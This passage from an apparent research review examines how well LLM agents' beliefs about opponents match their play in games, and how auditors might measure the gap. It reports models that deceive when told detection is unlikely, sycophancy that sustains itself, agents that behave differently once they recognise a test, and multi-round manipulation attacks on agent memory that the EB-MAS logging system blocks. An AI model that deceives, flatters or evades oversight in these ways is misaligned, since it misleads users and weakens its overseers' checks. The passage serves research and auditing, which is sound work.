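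Some evidence does link better beliefs to better results. *LLM-Hanabi* (2025) tested models in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Models' scores for reasoning about what another player was thinking correlated at 0.76 with their success in the game. For second-order reasoning, about what one player thinks another is thinking, the correlation was 0.58. But models trained to reason at length generally did better on both the reasoning tests and the game, so general ability may explain much of these correlations.

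Experiments that change a model's belief but keep the model the same avoid this problem, but their results conflict. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 its opponent's true belief in hide-and-seek, it chose the best available move far more often. When Sobotka and colleagues decoded beliefs from a model's activations and added them to its prompt, payoffs didn't reliably rise. An accurate belief improves an agent's play only if the agent can use it to choose a good move.

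Das and Dube's results also depend on which move was best. They compared rounds in which the model gave its true opponent a probability of at least 0.5 with rounds in which it gave less. Identifying the opponent made the most difference to whether the model chose the best move when that move was cooperation, as it is against tit-for-tat. It made less difference when defection was best, because the model already tended to defect when unsure. Before the model had set off grim trigger, its belief in the true opponent had no clear connection with choosing the best move.

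All these studies measure success in the game, which is not the same as good conduct towards others. Shi and colleagues also counted choices that benefited a model at the group's expense, but they didn't record what the model expected the other players to do, so their results can't show whether agents with larger gaps do more harm. A direct test would be to ask each agent for its beliefs in a separate copy of the game, then compare the size of its errors with its partners' losses.

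### Why a winning agent can be wrong

An agent that believes every opponent is a constant defector, and always defects, would be wrong about five of the six standard programs described at the start. Yet over 20 rounds it would outscore all five (the random player on average) and draw with the real constant defector. It would average 48 points a match, more than the 45 it would earn by always cooperating.

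If the agent chose the better of these two plans for each opponent, it would average 60, which is 12 points more than it does. Its win rate doesn't reveal this loss, because a win rate compares the agent's score with its opponent's, not with what the agent could have earned. The entire loss comes from games against tit-for-tat and grim trigger, so an auditor who left out those two opponents would find nothing wrong with the agent's score or its win rate.

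False beliefs are often harmless because many different beliefs lead to the same action. Das and Dube's model, for example, played almost perfectly against a random opponent it rarely identified. In the stag hunt, suppose an agent's stated belief and the true probability were unrelated, and each was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%. Both would still be on the same side of 75% in 62.5% of cases, and in those cases the agent would choose correctly.

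A harmless error can start to lose an agent points when the payoffs change. The agent that believed 0.95 when the truth was 0.80 lost nothing with hare worth 3 points. If hare were worth 3.3, stag would be the better choice only if the true probability were above 0.825. The agent would still hunt stag and would lose an average of 0.1 points a round. Extreme overconfidence, like that of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite about the hidden royal piece, is especially risky because a nearly certain agent will accept almost any stakes.

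### When a false belief sustains itself

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, argue that an agent can settle into harmful behaviour even if it reasons correctly from its beliefs. The cause is a misspecified model of the world, meaning that the explanations the agent can consider don't include the true one. Their theory comes from work by the economists Esponda and Pouzo, and the agent in it repeats two steps:

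1. Among the explanations it can represent, it adopts the one that best fits the results of its own actions.
2. It takes the action that looks best under that explanation.

A behaviour is stable if its results keep supporting the explanation that justifies it.

The first example is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with users even when they are wrong. Suppose users approve of 70% of sycophantic answers and 80% of honest ones. An agent that knew both rates would be honest. But the agent in the theory treats agreement and honesty as opposite ends of one scale, so it assumes the two approval rates add up to 100%. If it always agrees, it sees 70% approval, infers that honesty would get only 30%, and keeps agreeing. If it is always honest, it sees 80% approval, infers that agreement would get only 20%, and stays honest.

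For an agent that mixes the two, let *π* be the share of its answers that are sycophantic, and let *p*ₛ and *p*ₕ be the true approval rates for sycophantic and honest answers. Its estimate of the approval rate for sycophancy is then

*θ* = *πp*ₛ + (1 − *π*)(1 − *p*ₕ)

The agent prefers sycophancy when *θ* is above one half, which in this example happens when more than 60% of its answers have been sycophantic. Its early answers can therefore determine whether it ends up honest or sycophantic. To guarantee honesty, users must approve of honest answers more than half the time and of sycophantic ones less than half the time, so preferring honest answers isn't enough. If both rates are below one half, neither behaviour is stable and the agent moves back and forth between them.

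In the second example, an agent earns 10 points for honesty, 100 for a successful deception and −100 for a detected one. Deception earns more than honesty on average only if the chance of detection is below 45%. Suppose the true chance is 70%, so that deception earns −40 points on average. An agent that can't conceive of a chance above 10% will never estimate more than that, however often it is caught. It expects at least 80 points from each deception, so it continues. Its regret is zero under its own belief but 50 points per decision under the true chance of detection.

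An agent that can't believe the chance of detection is below 90% never deceives anyone, even if detection is impossible. In that case its belief is badly wrong and loses it 90 points per decision, but protects everyone else. An auditor should therefore record losses to the agent and losses to others separately.

The prisoner's dilemma can produce a similar trap. Suppose an agent assumes that every opponent cooperates with some fixed probability. Defection looks better whatever that probability is, so the agent defects against a tit-for-tat opponent, sees the opponent defect in return and concludes that the probability is low. The agent can estimate correctly how often the opponent cooperates and still miss that its own moves caused the defections.

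Xu and colleagues' argument assumes that the agent acts on its beliefs, which language models often fail to do. It also assumes that the agent's beliefs settle on the best-fitting explanation, but Sobotka and colleagues found that models' updates drifted away from Bayes' rule over time. Finally, it assumes that the agent never thinks of a new kind of explanation and that its environment stays the same, which rules out opponents that adapt. In the deception example, the agent starts out valuing a successful deception ten times as much as honesty, so the false belief removes a deterrent but doesn't create the motive.

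The researchers tested the theory on six models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2, by putting the ten most recent outcomes in the prompt. In the sycophancy test, models were almost always honest when honest answers usually earned approval and sycophantic ones usually didn't. They switched between the two most often when neither usually earned approval, as the theory predicts. But a model that tried the other kind of answer after each failure would also switch often then.

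In the deception test, the researchers set each model's beliefs about detection through its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives. Models whose prompt made detection seem very unlikely deceived almost every time, even as the true chance of detection approached 100%. Those whose prompt made it seem very likely almost never deceived, even when the true chance was zero. In both cases, the behaviour persisted after contrary evidence. However, a model may follow a belief in its system prompt as an instruction, even if it is able to believe something else. The test therefore doesn't show that models develop such fixed beliefs on their own.

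Xu and colleagues also claim that the range of an agent's beliefs governs deception, rather than the size of the penalty. Their own formula for the threshold contradicts this as a general rule:

Threshold = (payoff from success − payoff from honesty) / (payoff from success − payoff from detection)

Changing the payoff from detection from −100 to −1,000 lowers the estimated chance of detection at which the agent stops deceiving from 45% to about 8%. An agent that can conceive of at most a 10% chance of detection would then stop deceiving once experience had raised its estimate to that limit.

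### Would the same gap appear outside the game?

A mismatch that loses the agent a few points in a game matters more if the agent would make the same mistake in real work. One reason it might not is that the wording of a prompt can change how the agent plays. Huynh and colleagues found that the language of the prompt sometimes affected behaviour as much as the choice of model did. When Willis, Du and Leibo (2025) had models write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the format of the prompt affected whether aggressive or cooperative strategies did better. An auditor who uses only one wording can't separate the agent's tendencies from the effects of the prompt.

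Sobotka and colleagues compared models' internal and stated beliefs and got similar results when they presented their matrix games as financial decisions and The Chameleon as a search for a corporate spy. This makes it less likely that their result depends on models recognising a textbook game, but the new versions were still artificial tasks with fixed rules.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Experimenters can hide some of the clues. Das and Dube, for example, didn't name the game or the type of opponent, but their prompts still contained a payoff table that a model could recognise as a prisoner's dilemma. To measure this effect, an auditor could compare the mismatch in a plain game with the mismatch in a disguised version with the same payoffs. The auditor could also ask a separate copy of the model what it thinks the task is for, although the answer would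 be another self-report.

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso compared 25 models in 38 games. He varied the option labels but didn't run his planned tests of different cover stories and goals at scale. He cautions that nobody has tested whether the models' tendencies carry over to conversations with real economic stakes.

Affonso's results suggest that an audit can become outdated when a developer releases a new model, because a self-description that was accurate for the old model could be badly wrong for the new one. Cooperation in OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. Affonso overstates the first change when he writes that GPT-5 Mini defects 33 times more often than GPT-4o Mini. The defection rate rose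 from 49.7% to 93.7%, which is slightly less than double.

The length of the test also matters. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds and more than 54% of the time through round 9, but never in round 10, the known final round. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in that round. If Gemini 3 Pro had described itself as usually cooperative, the description would have matched most of its moves but been least accurate in the final round, when its partner could no longer retaliate.

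Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, tested prediction more directly. They analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models and used each model's behaviour in five to ten scenarios to forecast its behaviour in others. The forecasts explained about half of the variation on average (an R² of 0.51) and 70% at best. A short test can therefore help predict how a model will play in new scenarios. But those scenarios were also games, so the result doesn't show that play in games predicts conduct elsewhere, such as when negotiating on a customer's behalf.

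Za and colleagues also found that the same instruction to be "rational" moved different model families in opposite directions. Models cooperated with a copy of themselves no more than with a stranger whose choices were equally likely to match their own. Cooperation apparently depended on how likely the choices were to match, not on the other player's identity. An auditor who changes the description of an opponent may therefore also change the agent's beliefs about that opponent, and should ask for those beliefs again.

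### Logging belief updates

An auditor could record an agent's beliefs while it works instead of extrapolating from games. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a system for this, EB-MAS, in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*. It stores each belief with its strength, its uncertainty, the evidence for it, the reliability of the source and a score for how open it is to manipulation. "Belief" here means a stored commitment that can guide later actions.

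When a message arrives, a language model proposes a change to a stored belief. The system then traces the evidence to its origin and treats several messages from one origin as a single source. It accepts the change, reduces it, holds it for checking or rejects it, and logs the decision. The largest change it allows is

*η* × *Q* × (1 − *u*) × (1 − *r*)

where *η* sets the overall scale, *Q* is the quality of the evidence, *u* is the uncertainty of the belief and *r* is the risk that the message is manipulative. Take *η* = 1 and *u* = 0.2. With good evidence (*Q* = 0.9) and little sign of manipulation (*r* = 0.1), a belief could change by up to 0.65, so the system would accept a proposed increase of 0.5 in full. With weak evidence (*Q* = 0.4) and strong signs of manipulation (*r* = 0.8), it would cut the increase to 0.06. The system also keeps a history, so that many small changes can't gradually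 build a strong belief on little evidence.

Li and colleagues have tested prototypes in simulations and on benchmarks, but not in a deployed system. On 1,013 requests designed to produce deceptive answers, another language model judged 67.9% of Qwen3-VL-32B's direct answers unsafe. EB-MAS let unsafe answers through in 8.2% of cases and wrongly blocked 2.5% of harmless ones. In a test of 400 attacks on an agent's tools and memory, EB-MAS and a simple list of trusted tools each stopped every attack.

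A harder test spread the attacks over four rounds. Some sent the same claim through several apparently separate sources, and others changed a belief a little at a time:

| Defence for a GPT-4o-mini agent | Unsafe updates accepted, out of 240 | Legitimate updates wrongly blocked, out of 219 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 (30.8%) | 0 |
| List of verified sources | 24 (10.0%) | 0 |
| Classifier trained on source information | 20 (8.3%) | 10 (4.6%) |
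| EB-MAS without its checks for shared sources and accumulated changes | 74 (30.8%) | 0 |
| Full EB-MAS | 0 | 0 |

Without those two checks, EB-MAS did no better than the undefended agent, so the checks account for its whole advantage here. The attacks used the tactics that the checks look for, which makes the perfect score less surprising. The researchers call their results preliminary and list forged source records and corrupted registries among the attacks still to test.

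An auditor would find the log useful mainly for measuring persistence, because it would show what evidence the system received and whether the belief then changed. But these tests measured whether EB-MAS blocked bad updates, not whether agents acted on the beliefs it stored. A logged belief is still a kind of stated belief, so the auditor would have to compare it with the agent's behaviour, just as they would an answer to a question.
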